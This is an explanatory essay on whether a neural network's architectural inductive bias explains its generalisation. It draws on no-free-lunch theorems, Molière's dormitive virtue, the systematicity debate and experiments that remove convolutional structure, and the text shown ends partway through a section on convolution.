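# Does architectural inductive bias explain how neural networks generalise?

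## What it means to explain generalisation by architecture

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimiser, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples and changes the weights in small steps until the errors are low. People usually build networks to handle photographs, sentences or measurements that were not in the training data, and a network generalises when it gives correct or systematic outputs on those.

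The training examples alone cannot determine what the output for a new input should be. Inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes training end at some functions more often than at others that fit the data equally well. Many researchers look for this bias in the network's architecture, which is fixed before the weights have any values. The architecture consists of the layers, the connections between them, the sharing of weights among connections, and the activation functions, the simple nonlinear operations that units apply to their inputs.

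The claim is usually that a network generalises because of its inductive bias. A slide in Isola's *Lecture 6* (2024), from an MIT course on deep learning, has an arrow from "Why do they generalize?" to "What are their inductive biases?" *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022) attributes the success of convolutional networks in image recognition to a built-in bias towards classifications that stay the same when the image shifts. The claim also underlies practical advice, as when Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, tell mathematicians to choose an architecture whose bias matches the structure of their data.

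Explaining generalisation by architectural inductive bias may be circular. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* defines a learner as biased towards the functions that it generalises with low error. That definition is sensible for finding out which functions a given circuit learns easily. But under it, saying that a network generalises well on certain functions because it is biased towards them only repeats that it generalises well on them.

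Replacing "inductive bias" with "a preference for simplicity" does not automatically help. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any preference can be called a preference for simplicity, because one can always invent a code that gives the favoured functions the shortest descriptions. To be informative, the claim must describe the favoured structure without relying on the fact that the network generalises well.

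### Why some bias is unavoidable

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule for telling tasty bowls from the rest assigns one of two labels to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Now suppose a learner has the labels for six kinds, all of them "not tasty", and the two left over are the hot, bright bowls. Four of the 256 rules fit the six labels perfectly:

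| Rule | Hot, bright, not reeking | Hot, bright, reeking |
|---|---|---|
| A | not tasty | not tasty |
| B | not tasty | tasty |
| C | tasty | not tasty |
| D | tasty | tasty |

A learner that answers "not tasty" twice gets both bowls right if A is the true rule, one right under B or C, and none under D. Any other pair of answers also gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and none under the fourth. After six bad bowls, a seventh seems likely to be bad only because we assume that similar bowls taste alike, which the six labels do not tell us.

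Ebtekar and colleagues note that with *n* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* labelled examples, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the examples, and for any unseen input, equal numbers of these functions give each of the *k* outputs. In their example, a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions do this. Most people would guess f(x) = x and expect 0 to return 0. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the same three points and returns 9 for 0.

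The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that any learner without bias can only repeat its training labels. Gordon and desJardins cite his definition, under which a bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule to another when both fit the examples. Without a bias, a learner can't choose an answer for an unseen case, because half of all the yes-or-no rules that fit the examples give one answer and half give the other.

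In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned the point into what researchers now call the no-free-lunch theorems. If we treat every possible true rule as equally likely and count errors only on inputs outside the training set, every learning algorithm has the same expected error, which is one half when there are two labels. Choosing the method that does best on held-out examples then works no better, on average, than choosing the one that does worst.

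Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that reading relies far too heavily on treating all rules as "equally likely". Weighting all rules equally means assuming that every unseen label is a coin toss, whatever the data have shown so far, which would make learning impossible. They see no reason to accept this assumption. Wolpert himself denied that algorithms perform alike in practice; his claim was about what one can prove without assumptions about the world. A weaker result holds without assuming that all rules are equally likely. For any algorithm that takes in only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

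The No Free Lunch theorems are therefore compatible with generalisation, and with some biases working better than others on the problems people actually have. But every learner that beats chance anywhere has an inductive bias, including those that fail on the task in hand, so merely having one cannot explain why others succeed. Success depends on how well the bias fits the problem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for this, in which performance depends on the inner product of two lists of numbers, a measure of how closely they line up. Each list has an entry for every possible target function, with one list describing the learning algorithm and the other the problems it faces.

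Saying that the bias itself came from experience doesn't ultimately help either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to whole problems instead of single inputs and find that past problems determine nothing about the next one. In their toy model of evolution, each creature carries one hard-wired function on the numbers 0 to 18 and dies when it gives a wrong answer. After three days of tests, every survivor is right about all three inputs. But if the first generation contained all functions in equal numbers, the survival rate on the fourth day is still 1 in 19, the same as chance, because selection can only strengthen a bias that the first population already had.

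### Where a network's preferences come from

A bias can work by excluding some functions entirely. A learner that can only draw straight lines between two classes, for example, will never return a curve, however much data it sees. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish such a restriction from a preference, which leaves all the functions available but favours some of them. Large networks exclude very little, since they can fit even randomly assigned labels, so a bias that explains their generalisation must be mostly a preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a flexible space of functions combined with a preference for the simpler ones that fit the data.

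A network's inductive bias can come from its architecture, its starting weights, the optimiser or the data. The architecture determines which functions the network can compute and what share of the possible weight settings computes each one. The starting weights determine where among those settings training begins. They may be random or come from earlier training on other data, in which case two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently. For that reason, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) treat starting weights as a separate source of inductive bias in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*.

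The optimiser matters because many weight settings fit the data, and it helps determine which one training reaches. The clearest case is linear regression with at least as many features as examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that SGD then provably ends at the solution with the smallest overall weights, although the training objective does not penalise large weights. This result requires a suitable starting point, such as all weights at zero, so it depends on both the optimiser and the starting weights.

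The definition of inductive bias excludes the training data, but the data are still a rival explanation for how a network generalises. If a network gives the same label to a photograph and a shifted copy of it, the cause may be its architecture or the presence of shifted copies in the training set. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists manipulation of the training data, alongside architecture and training algorithm, as a way for designers to introduce a bias.

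These sources are hard to tell apart in practice, and researchers have long disagreed about how much the optimiser and the architecture each contribute. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes the common belief that SGD produces the preference for simple functions, but cites work that found the preference in untrained networks.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) mathematically analyses a learner that, instead of using an optimiser, picks weights uniformly at random, within fixed bounds, from all the settings that fit the training data. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* can compute the true function, while the learner uses a larger network of width *W* and depth *D* and has *n* examples. The probability of a wrong output on a new input is then at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The small network fits inside the large one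 in very many ways, so settings that reproduce its function fill far more of the weight space than settings that fit the examples but give wrong outputs on other inputs.

Nobody could run this learner on a real problem, and the guarantee is useful only where a small network can compute the true function. The result shows that good generalisation does not require a clever optimiser, but it doesn't settle how much SGD contributes in the networks people train. Even here, "architecture alone" is a slight overstatement, because the result depends on drawing the weights uniformly from a bounded range.

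### Fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks

In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so each unit in the first layer has 3,072 weights. Nothing in the layout indicates which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the layout would suit the scrambled images as well as the originals.

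A convolutional network uses small filters instead of these all-to-all connections. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels needs 27 weights for a colour image, and the network applies the same 27 at every position. This design provides locality, which means that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input. It also provides equivariance, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. If a cat moves two pixels to the left in the image, the filter's map of responses also moves two pixels to the left, apart from effects at the image's edge.

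Equivariance differs from invariance, in which the output does not change at all. The label "cat", for example, should be invariant to shifts in the image. Pooling, which averages or otherwise merges neighbouring responses, brings a network closer to invariance. Locality also weakens with depth, because a second 3-by-3 layer draws on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and each further layer draws on a larger one. Bencomo and colleagues point out that standard convolution is not equivariant to rotations or changes of size.

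A transformer takes in a sequence of pieces, such as words or small patches of an image. Its central operation is self-attention. For each position, the network uses the contents of the pieces to compute how much weight to give every position in the sequence, then combines information from those positions according to the weights. One layer can therefore connect the first word of a text with the last, so the design has no built-in locality. It also has no built-in order, because shuffling the pieces only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers make order matter by adding a position signal to each piece, and how the network uses that signal depends heavily on training.

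### What an explanation might answer

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, separates the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of how to improve one that already generalises reasonably well. The first question is puzzling because a network with enough capacity could fit the training data perfectly and still label the test images in nearly any way. With ten classes and 100 test images, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, and only one is entirely right. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) drew the same distinction earlier and observed that many different architectures generalise fairly well once they are large enough to fit the data.

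A design feature cannot explain generalisation across neural networks if networks without it also generalise. Convolution is one such feature, because fully connected networks generalise without it. It may still be an excellent explanation of why one network outperforms another on photographs.

Sometimes the question is why a network extends the data by one rule rather than another, without assuming that either is correct. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained small networks on only four strings of nine letters. The target output was the middle letter, and the other eight letters were identical to each other. "Copy the middle letter" fits those strings, but so do "copy the fifth letter" and "give the rarest letter". These rules can give different outputs on new strings. In *abaaa*, for example, the middle letter is *a* and the rarest is *b*. Of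 100 transformers with different random starting weights, 79 gave the rarest letter on every test string, while 84 of 100 convolutional networks always copied the fifth.

An earlier study attributed the middle-letter rule to transformers because its test strings could not distinguish the middle letter from the rarest. The reliability of a measured bias therefore depends on which alternative rules the study considered. The training data also affected which rule the networks learned. When Wilson and Frank trained networks on strings of several lengths, making short strings more common than long ones shifted the convolutional networks from choosing the rarest letter towards choosing the middle one, though not consistently. The transformers still chose the rarest letter.

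An account that mentions only the learner cannot explain why the same network succeeds on one task and fails on another, because the learner is the same in both cases. For example, a learner biased towards low-degree polynomials finds f(x) = x from a handful of points. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the same bias is disastrous for a function that returns 0 for every number below 10 and 10 for every other number, which most people would also call simple.

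Sterkenburg and colleagues find this gap in much of the current literature. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect a small class of functions with a small difference between training error and test error. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, so anyone who explains generalisation by a network's preference for simple functions must still explain why simple functions should be the right ones for the data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) likewise concludes that identifying the biases of deep networks can only be a starting point.

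## When does a built-in structure explain a behaviour?

Some suspect that "inductive bias" is only another name for good generalisation. This is a new version of an old complaint about explaining what a thing does by saying it has the power to do it. Cognitive scientists have also argued since 1988 over whether the mind's architecture explains an orderly pattern in what people can think. Most of what we should require of an explanation by built-in structure came up in these two disputes.

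### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a panel of doctors asks a medical student why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors applaud and admit him to the profession. The phrase has become a byword for failed explanations, as Taylor recounts in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*.

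Philosophers of the period made the same complaint. Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". Locke thought that explaining digestion by a digestive faculty amounts to saying that something able to digest does the digesting. Malebranche objected that philosophers credited fire with a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening or softening things. Anyone can do the same with a neural network by positing a new inductive bias for each regularity in its outputs.

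Taylor describes two objections, one for each reading of "dormitive virtue". If the virtue is only the fact that opium reliably puts people to sleep, the student's answer is circular. If it is some further thing hidden in the opium, the answer isn't circular, but the virtue is mysterious, because the only evidence for it is the sleep it is supposed to explain. Other critics care less about circularity and want more causal detail.

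The doctor's answer does contain some information, though. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, and that this information can be very limited. He imagines opium merchants who know that their product is inert. Whenever a patient takes it, they sneak in and administer a real sleeping drug. Sleep would then follow opium every time, although the opium did nothing. The doctor's answer rules out this story by placing the cause in the opium itself.

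Crediting a network's success to its architecture is informative because it implies that the success did not come from the training data alone. The claim still needs testing, because a network that learned everything from its data can behave just like one with a helpful architecture.

Some philosophers go further and hold that dispositions can give substantive explanations. Alexander Bird, for example, says there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium because uranium is disposed to chain-react and explode before it gets that large. Taylor thinks that whether such explanations succeed depends partly on metaphysics and partly on who is asking. An explanation must report something the behaviour really depends on, and the dependence must be of a kind that suits the occasion. In a clinic, people usually want a mechanism, partly because it shows them where to intervene.

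By 1971, most pharmacologists believed in a "morphine receptor", a site in the body that morphine fits, because only molecules of a very particular shape relieved pain as morphine does (Cox and Toll, 2022, *Contributions of the International Narcotics Research Conference to Opioid Research*). Nobody had yet measured one directly, because drugs stick to all sorts of tissue and the receptors were so scarce that the irrelevant sticking swamped the signal.

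Avram Goldstein suggested using a pair of mirror-image molecules. Levorphanol relieves pain and its mirror image, dextrorphan, does not, but both also bind to many other sites in tissue. If a large dose of dextrorphan occupies those other sites, any radioactive levorphanol that still binds should be on the opioid receptor. Goldstein's own signal was tiny, but in 1973 Candace Pert and Solomon Snyder showed strong, specific binding in rat brain using radioactive naloxone, a drug that blocks morphine's effects.

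Animal brains have a receptor for opiates, which is odd because opiates come from a plant. Researchers predicted that the body must make its own substance that activates the receptor, and in 1975 John Hughes, Hans Kosterlitz and their colleagues identified two, which they called enkephalins. The receptor therefore led to a discovery that had nothing to do with opium, and the enkephalins partly explained why an animal's brain responds to opiates.

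Later experiments removed the structure. *Interactions of the opioid and cannabinoid systems in reward* reports that in mice bred without the mu receptor, one of several opioid receptors, morphine neither relieved pain nor acted as a reward. The effects on sleep are mixed. *Electrocortical changes associating sedation and respiratory depression by the opioid analgesic fentanyl* describes several ways in which opioids acting on mu receptors can lower arousal, including by inhibiting brainstem circuits. But morphine can also keep rodents awake. According to *Mu-opioid receptor-expressing neurons in the paraventricular thalamus modulate chronic morphine-induced wake alterations*, morphine quietens sleep-promoting neurons in rats, and a drug that blocks the mu receptor prevents this. Saying that opium has a "dormitive virtue" gives no hint that morphine, its main ingredient, might keep an animal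 awake, whereas someone who knows which neurons carry the receptor can at least begin to work out when it will.

### Naming an effect and analysing a capacity

Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that scientific laws in general explain no more than Molière's student does, because they describe what happens but not why. Psychologists call many of their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaker's mouth hear a consonant like the one the mouth appears to make. Citing the McGurk effect doesn't explain why a particular listener heard that consonant, because the effect is just that people hear it under those conditions. "Simplicity bias" can likewise name a regularity in what networks learn that itself needs explaining.

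We also can't tell whether a built-in structure explains a behaviour from how accurately we can predict that behaviour. For centuries people who didn't understand the tides predicted them from tables, and Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. Conversely, we understand the forces on a falling leaf well enough, but predicting its path is practically impossible.

For Cummins, explaining a capacity means analysing it into simpler capacities and describing how they are organised. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do a simple task and the tasks happen in the right order. No station can make a car by itself, and if one could, the analysis would leave that capacity unexplained.

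Cummins's other example is two machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in school, multiplying digit by digit and adding the partial products. The other adds the same number over and over. Their answers are identical, but the repeated adder takes about twice as long to compute 24 × *N* as 12 × *N*, whereas the running time of the school method depends roughly on how many digits the multiplier has. We can't tell from the answers which structure is inside, but we can from the timing, at least to begin with. Cummins also imagines a machine that works out how long a repeated adder would take and delays its answers to match. One might detect the imitation by disabling the timer and finding that the machine still multiplies.

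Similarly, two neural networks may label the same photographs correctly for different reasons. Success on ordinary test images is then weak evidence for either account of how they do it. Their mistakes, their responses to unusual inputs and the effects of deliberately damaging them tend to reveal more.

### John loves Mary

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units with adjustable connections. They started from the observation that thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Similarly, English speakers who can say one of these also know how to say the other.

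"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" compares knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. A traveller could memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is learned separately. Native speakers never have gaps like this in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, where someone can know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer".

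In a classical architecture, thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. Suppose that a noun phrase followed by a transitive verb and a second noun phrase always makes a sentence. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences. Anyone who knows the rule and the three expressions can form all four.

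*Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (Aizawa, 2020) compares the classical account of thought with a deliberately crude rival. The rival mind has four indivisible symbols, ◆, ♥, ♣ and ♠, which mean that John loves John, John loves Mary, Mary loves John and Mary loves Mary. Losing ♥, the thought that John loves Mary, would not affect ♣, the thought that Mary loves John. A classical mind builds both thoughts from "John", "loves", "Mary" and a rule that joins them, so it can lose one thought only by losing a part that the other also needs. The classical account also explains, without further assumptions, why the thoughts that come and go together are about the same people and the same relation.

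Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that connectionist networks have nothing that plays this role. Whether a network that accepts "A and B" also infers "A" depends on its connection strengths, which depend on the statistics of its training. Different training could produce a network that makes the inference for some sentences but not others.

Connectionists replied by building models. Paul Smolensky, for example, represented a structured thought by multiplying lists of numbers that represented its parts. The result, called a tensor product, contains no literal copy of "John" or "Mary", though suitable operations can recover them. A 1994 paper, *On being systematically connectionist*, lists half a dozen such efforts and says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Connectionists also faced a dilemma, which McLaughlin describes in *Systematicity redux*. A connectionist theory that can't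 explain systematicity is inadequate, but one that explains it by building a classical symbol system out of units is no alternative to the classical theory.

Some neural networks can behave systematically. Cummins cites a proof by Smolensky and two colleagues that for any parser written in a certain programming language, one can construct a network that produces the same parses. Researchers have also trained networks that combine known parts in new ways. But these results don't show whether the architecture was responsible, because the designers chose the weights or the training to produce the systematic behaviour.

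### Aizawa's standard

Aizawa pressed this point in his book *The Systematicity Arguments* and applied it to classical theories as well. He argues that a theory must show why thought *has* to be systematic if the theory is true, not just that it can be. Phillips (2007), in a review of the book, illustrates the problem with an invented case. Suppose that networks with an even number of units were systematic and networks with an odd number were not. A connectionist could fit the facts by assuming that all minds have an even number of units, but this would not explain them, because the only reason for the assumption would be to get the right answer.

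Classical theories have the same problem, because a grammar can combine symbols without being systematic. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, contrast a grammar that produces all four sentences about John and Mary with one that can put either name in either role and produces "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". For example, a grammar with just two patterns, "John loves …" and "… loves Mary", and either name allowed in the gap, yields only "John loves John", "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Mary". Having symbols with parts therefore doesn't guarantee systematicity, so classical theorists must also assume that minds have systematic grammars.

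Aizawa uses an example from astronomy to show what makes one explanation better than another. Mars normally drifts one way against the stars, but occasionally it reverses for a while. This would never happen if the planets simply circled the Earth, so Ptolemaic astronomers added epicycles, smaller circles whose centres travel around the Earth. Copernicus's theory needs no such addition. The Earth moves faster on an inner orbit, so it periodically overtakes Mars, which then appears to move backwards. Both theories can accommodate the reversals, but Aizawa considers Copernicus's explanation better because they follow from the basic layout of his theory.

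Phillips and Wilson, following Aizawa, call an assumption ad hoc if it is unconnected to the rest of the theory, serves only to fit the data, and cannot be confirmed independently. Extra assumptions are not a problem in themselves. If Ptolemy's followers had been able to see Jupiter's moons, they would have had independent evidence that one body can circle another that is itself moving.

The historical comparison is complicated. Crupi quotes Thomas Kuhn's remark that each of Copernicus's original arguments concerned an observation that either his system or Ptolemy's could explain, and Pierre Duhem even concluded that logic was on the side of Copernicus's opponents. Philosophers also disagree about what "ad hoc" means. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler rejects both the popular view that such hypotheses lack independent empirical support and the view that the label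 is a matter of taste. He proposes defining them in terms of coherence.

Defenders of the classical theory replied that it had always postulated only grammars that generate exactly the thoughts a person can have. *Analogy, Cognitive Architecture and Universal Construction* objects that, even if this is granted, the theory still lacks a principle that guarantees such grammars. Phillips and Wilson look for one in category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with structures and the maps between them. One of its constructions, called a product, pairs two things so that each can always be recovered, and is unique up to relabelling. The systematic grammar can realise a product of lovers and beloveds, but the defective one cannot. This gives a principled reason to exclude the defective grammar, though it leaves open why human thought should be built from products.

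Read strictly, Aizawa's standard is probably too demanding for neural networks, whose behaviour almost always depends on training as well as architecture. Phillips himself wonders whether an example from planetary astronomy suits cognitive science, where explanations may take other forms, like explaining why water freezes by what it is made of. A fairer standard would require the behaviour to follow from the architecture together with explicit assumptions that can be checked separately. "All minds are even" would fail this standard, but "the optimiser finds weights that fit the training data" can meet it, because one can check how well the trained network fits the data.

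It also helps to say precisely what needs explaining. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz (2025) argues that the long debate over recombining parts has obscured a richer ideal, in which a whole body of thought is consistent, coherent, comprehensive and based on few principles. An architecture might account for recombination without contributing to consistency. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, which discusses deep networks as models of the brain, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues similarly recommend specifying which phenomenon a model is supposed to explain and which part of the model explains it. For example, the arrangement of the layers may be informative about vision even if the learning rule is nothing like the brain's.

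### Changing the structure

According to the philosopher James Woodward, to explain something is to show what it depends on, which one can find out, at least in principle, by intervening. An ideal intervention changes one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. In the opium example, one could give patients the drug where no merchant can reach them. If they still fall asleep, Lewis's story is false. If they stay awake, the sleep depended on something other than the opium.

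Hitchcock and Woodward describe explanation as showing patterns of dependence, meaning how a system would change under various conditions. On their account, one explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation holds under a wider range of changes. A finding that sharing weights helps a network of one size on one set of images is therefore shallow. It would be deeper if it covered how much sharing helps as the size of the network, the number of examples and the kind of image vary.

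It is hard to change only one thing about a network's architecture. If a researcher removes weight sharing from a convolutional network, so that each position in the image gets its own filter, the network also gains many more parameters, and the old learning rate may no longer suit it. If the new network generalises worse, the cause could be the loss of sharing, the extra parameters or the learning rate. A careful experiment would compare it with a network of similar size that keeps the sharing, and would tune the training of both equally well.

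If removing the built-in structure doesn't change the behaviour, that is informative too, unless the network has learned an equivalent from its data. In that case, the right conclusion would be that the structure is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, which is a much weaker claim than that it has no effect.

### Stories fitted afterwards

Psychologists also debated built-in preferences in 2012. Bayesian models treat perception and thought as combining evidence with a prior, a set of expectations held before seeing the evidence. For example, people tend to underestimate the speed of faint moving patterns. One Bayesian explanation is that the visual system has a prior favouring slow movement, which has more influence when the evidence is poor.

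Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. They argued that the models were unfalsifiable because modellers can alter the prior, the assumed reliability of the evidence and the assumed penalties for error in many arbitrary ways until the model fits. They added that Bayesian models rarely predicted data better than simpler rivals. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed what the models were for and how researchers used them, and had not compared the Bayesian framework with any specific alternative.

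Whether a prior explains a behaviour depends on where the prior came from. A modeller who chose the prior "things move slowly" because it produces a motion illusion has explained little. If somebody had first measured how fast things usually move across the eye, and a prior based on those measurements produced the illusion, the explanation would be much better. It would also show why the expectation is sensible in that environment.

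Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, made to fit one surprising result, from broad explanatory theories that apply beyond it. To show how easy it is to produce a narrow hypothesis, they made one up based on how many of a network's rounded weights were prime. That count closely tracked performance on the test data in published examples of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows, and of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later.

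One tongue-in-cheek suggestion is that training may favour prime-valued weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data. The example is instructive because the number of prime weights is well defined and can be computed without any test labels, so the explanation isn't circular. But there is no reason to expect it to hold for another network, and controlling the number of primes would not improve a network.

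Given a network's weights and an input, anyone can compute every activation and the output exactly. In one sense this calculation explains everything the network does, but it gives no general principle. Thompson similarly observes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that we already know the precise function any given network computes, so if the network still seems opaque, we must want to know something else about it.

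Jeffares and van der Schaar care mostly about practical value, and they accept that two equally accurate explanations can differ in usefulness. That is a reasonable way to choose research projects. But their requirement that a theory predict something beyond the data that inspired it matters more for deciding whether an architecture is responsible for a behaviour, because a true explanation may have no engineering value.

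### Six tests

The following six tests combine arguments discussed above, though no one cited proposes them as a set. The independent description test answers Glanvill and Locke's charge of circularity. The derivation test relaxes Aizawa's standard, and the intervention test comes from Woodward. The new prediction test draws on Jeffares and van der Schaar and on the history of the opiate receptor. The rival sources test is modelled on Lewis's merchants. The test of match to the task comes from the argument over Bayesian priors and from the no-free-lunch theorems.

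| Test | Question | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent description | Can one state or measure the structure without using the behaviour it is meant to explain? | "Each unit connects to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels." | "The network favours the functions on which it generalises well." |
| Derivation | Does the behaviour follow from the structure together with stated assumptions? | Using one filter everywhere makes the responses shift when the image shifts. | Joining units into a network leaves it open whether they will be systematic. |
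| Intervention | Does the behaviour change when one changes the structure and holds the data and training fixed? | Networks lose the ability when each position gets its own filter. | Networks do equally well with and without the shared filter. |
| New prediction | Does the explanation forecast results not yet seen, including failures? | The opiate receptor led researchers to expect a natural opioid, which they then found. | Somebody picks the prime count after seeing the curves, and it forecasts nothing else. |
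| Rival sources | Have researchers ruled out the data, the optimiser and the starting weights as sources of the same behaviour? | The difference persists across optimisers and random starts, with no shifted images in training. | A network recognises shifted photographs after training on shifted photographs. |
| Match to the task | Is there an account of why this structure suits these data? | An object can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a filter useful in one place is useful in others. | "The network prefers simple functions", with no reason to expect a simple answer. |

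An explanation can be useful without passing every test. Whether the structure matches the task matters when explaining why a network succeeds, but much less when explaining why it picked one rule over another, as with Wilson and Frank's letter strings. However, without an independent description of the structure, there is hardly an explanation to test.

An explanation can often pass one test easily. The prime count, for example, has an independent description but little else to support it. A flawless derivation may concern an idealised network that nobody trains, and even a clean intervention may show that a structure matters without showing how. Colaço and colleagues advise asking how much explanatory information a model conveys. The same question applies to an architectural explanation, which can be right about one aspect of a network's behaviour and leave the rest unexplained.

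Evidence on the different tests also tends to arrive at different times. Pharmacologists inferred the opiate receptor from the shapes of drugs before 1971, detected it in 1973 and confirmed in 1975 their prediction that the body makes its own opioid. They identified the receptor genes only in the early 1990s, as Cox and Toll describe, and until then nobody could breed mice without the receptor and test morphine on them.

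## Convolution and image recognition

In 2012 the convolutional network AlexNet won a contest to sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) reports these figures and gives the usual explanation, that convolutional networks succeed because they apply the same small filters across the whole image, which suits the local structure and repeated features of photographs.

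An edge or a corner occupies only a few neighbouring pixels, so a small filter can detect it, and the same filter is useful wherever the edge or corner appears. This plausibly explains why convolution suits image recognition, but not how much locality and weight sharing each contribute, or whether a network without them would learn the same thing from its data.

### Counting the weights

Suppose a layer takes in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and computes 64 numbers at every pixel, or 65,536 outputs in total. A convolutional layer applies the same 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, at every position. A locally connected layer uses filters of the same size but has a separate set of 64 for each position.

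| Layer | Weights per output | Separate sets of weights | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 | 65,536 | 201,326,592 |
| Locally connected | 27 | 65,536 | 1,769,472 |
| Convolutional | 27 | 64 | 1,728 |

Locality therefore divides the number of weights by about 114, and sharing divides it by a further 1,024.

A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with restrictions on its weights. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, illustrate this with a filter of 2 by 2 pixels on a tiny image that has pixels 1 to 3 in its top row and 4 to 6 in its bottom row. The filter fits in two places, so the layer has two outputs:

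| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ |

A fully connected layer could put any twelve numbers in this table. Locality sets four of them to zero, and weight sharing makes the other eight into four equal pairs. Convolution easily passes the independent description test because we can write down the zeros and the repeats before the network processes any photographs.

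The table also means that a large enough fully connected network can compute every function that a convolutional network can. If it does worse on photographs, training failed to find the right function, even though the network could compute it.

### Taking the structure away

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, removed sharing and then locality from two convolutional networks. The deep one had eight convolutional layers and the shallow one had a single convolutional layer, each followed by two fully connected layers. The task was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. These are the accuracies on test images after 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set:

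| Version | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|
| Local filters, shared | 89.79% | 87.05% |
| Local filters, not shared | 86.07% | 85.86% |
| Fully connected | 63.62% | 78.63% |

Removing weight sharing lowered the deep network's score by about 4 points and the shallow network's by about 1. Removing locality as well lowered their scores by a further 22 and 7 points respectively. On photographs of house numbers, sharing made almost no difference to the deep network, and the shallow one did slightly better without it. Most of the benefit of convolution on these tasks therefore came from local connections, although sharing reduces the number of weights in a layer by a larger factor than locality does.

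This is a fairly good intervention test. Removing weight sharing only increased the shallow network from 138 million weights to 147 million, because most of its weights were in later layers, so the extra weights are unlikely to explain much. Neyshabur also tuned several training settings for each network. However, all the networks trained on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. The copies may have taught the networks without sharing some of what sharing builds in. If so, the experiment understates the value of sharing.

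d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, asked when during training the restrictions matter. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, without altered copies, and saved its weights at various points. They then rewrote each saved network as a fully connected one by filling in the zeros and repeats, as in the small table above. The rewritten network initially gives exactly the same outputs, but further training can change every weight independently.

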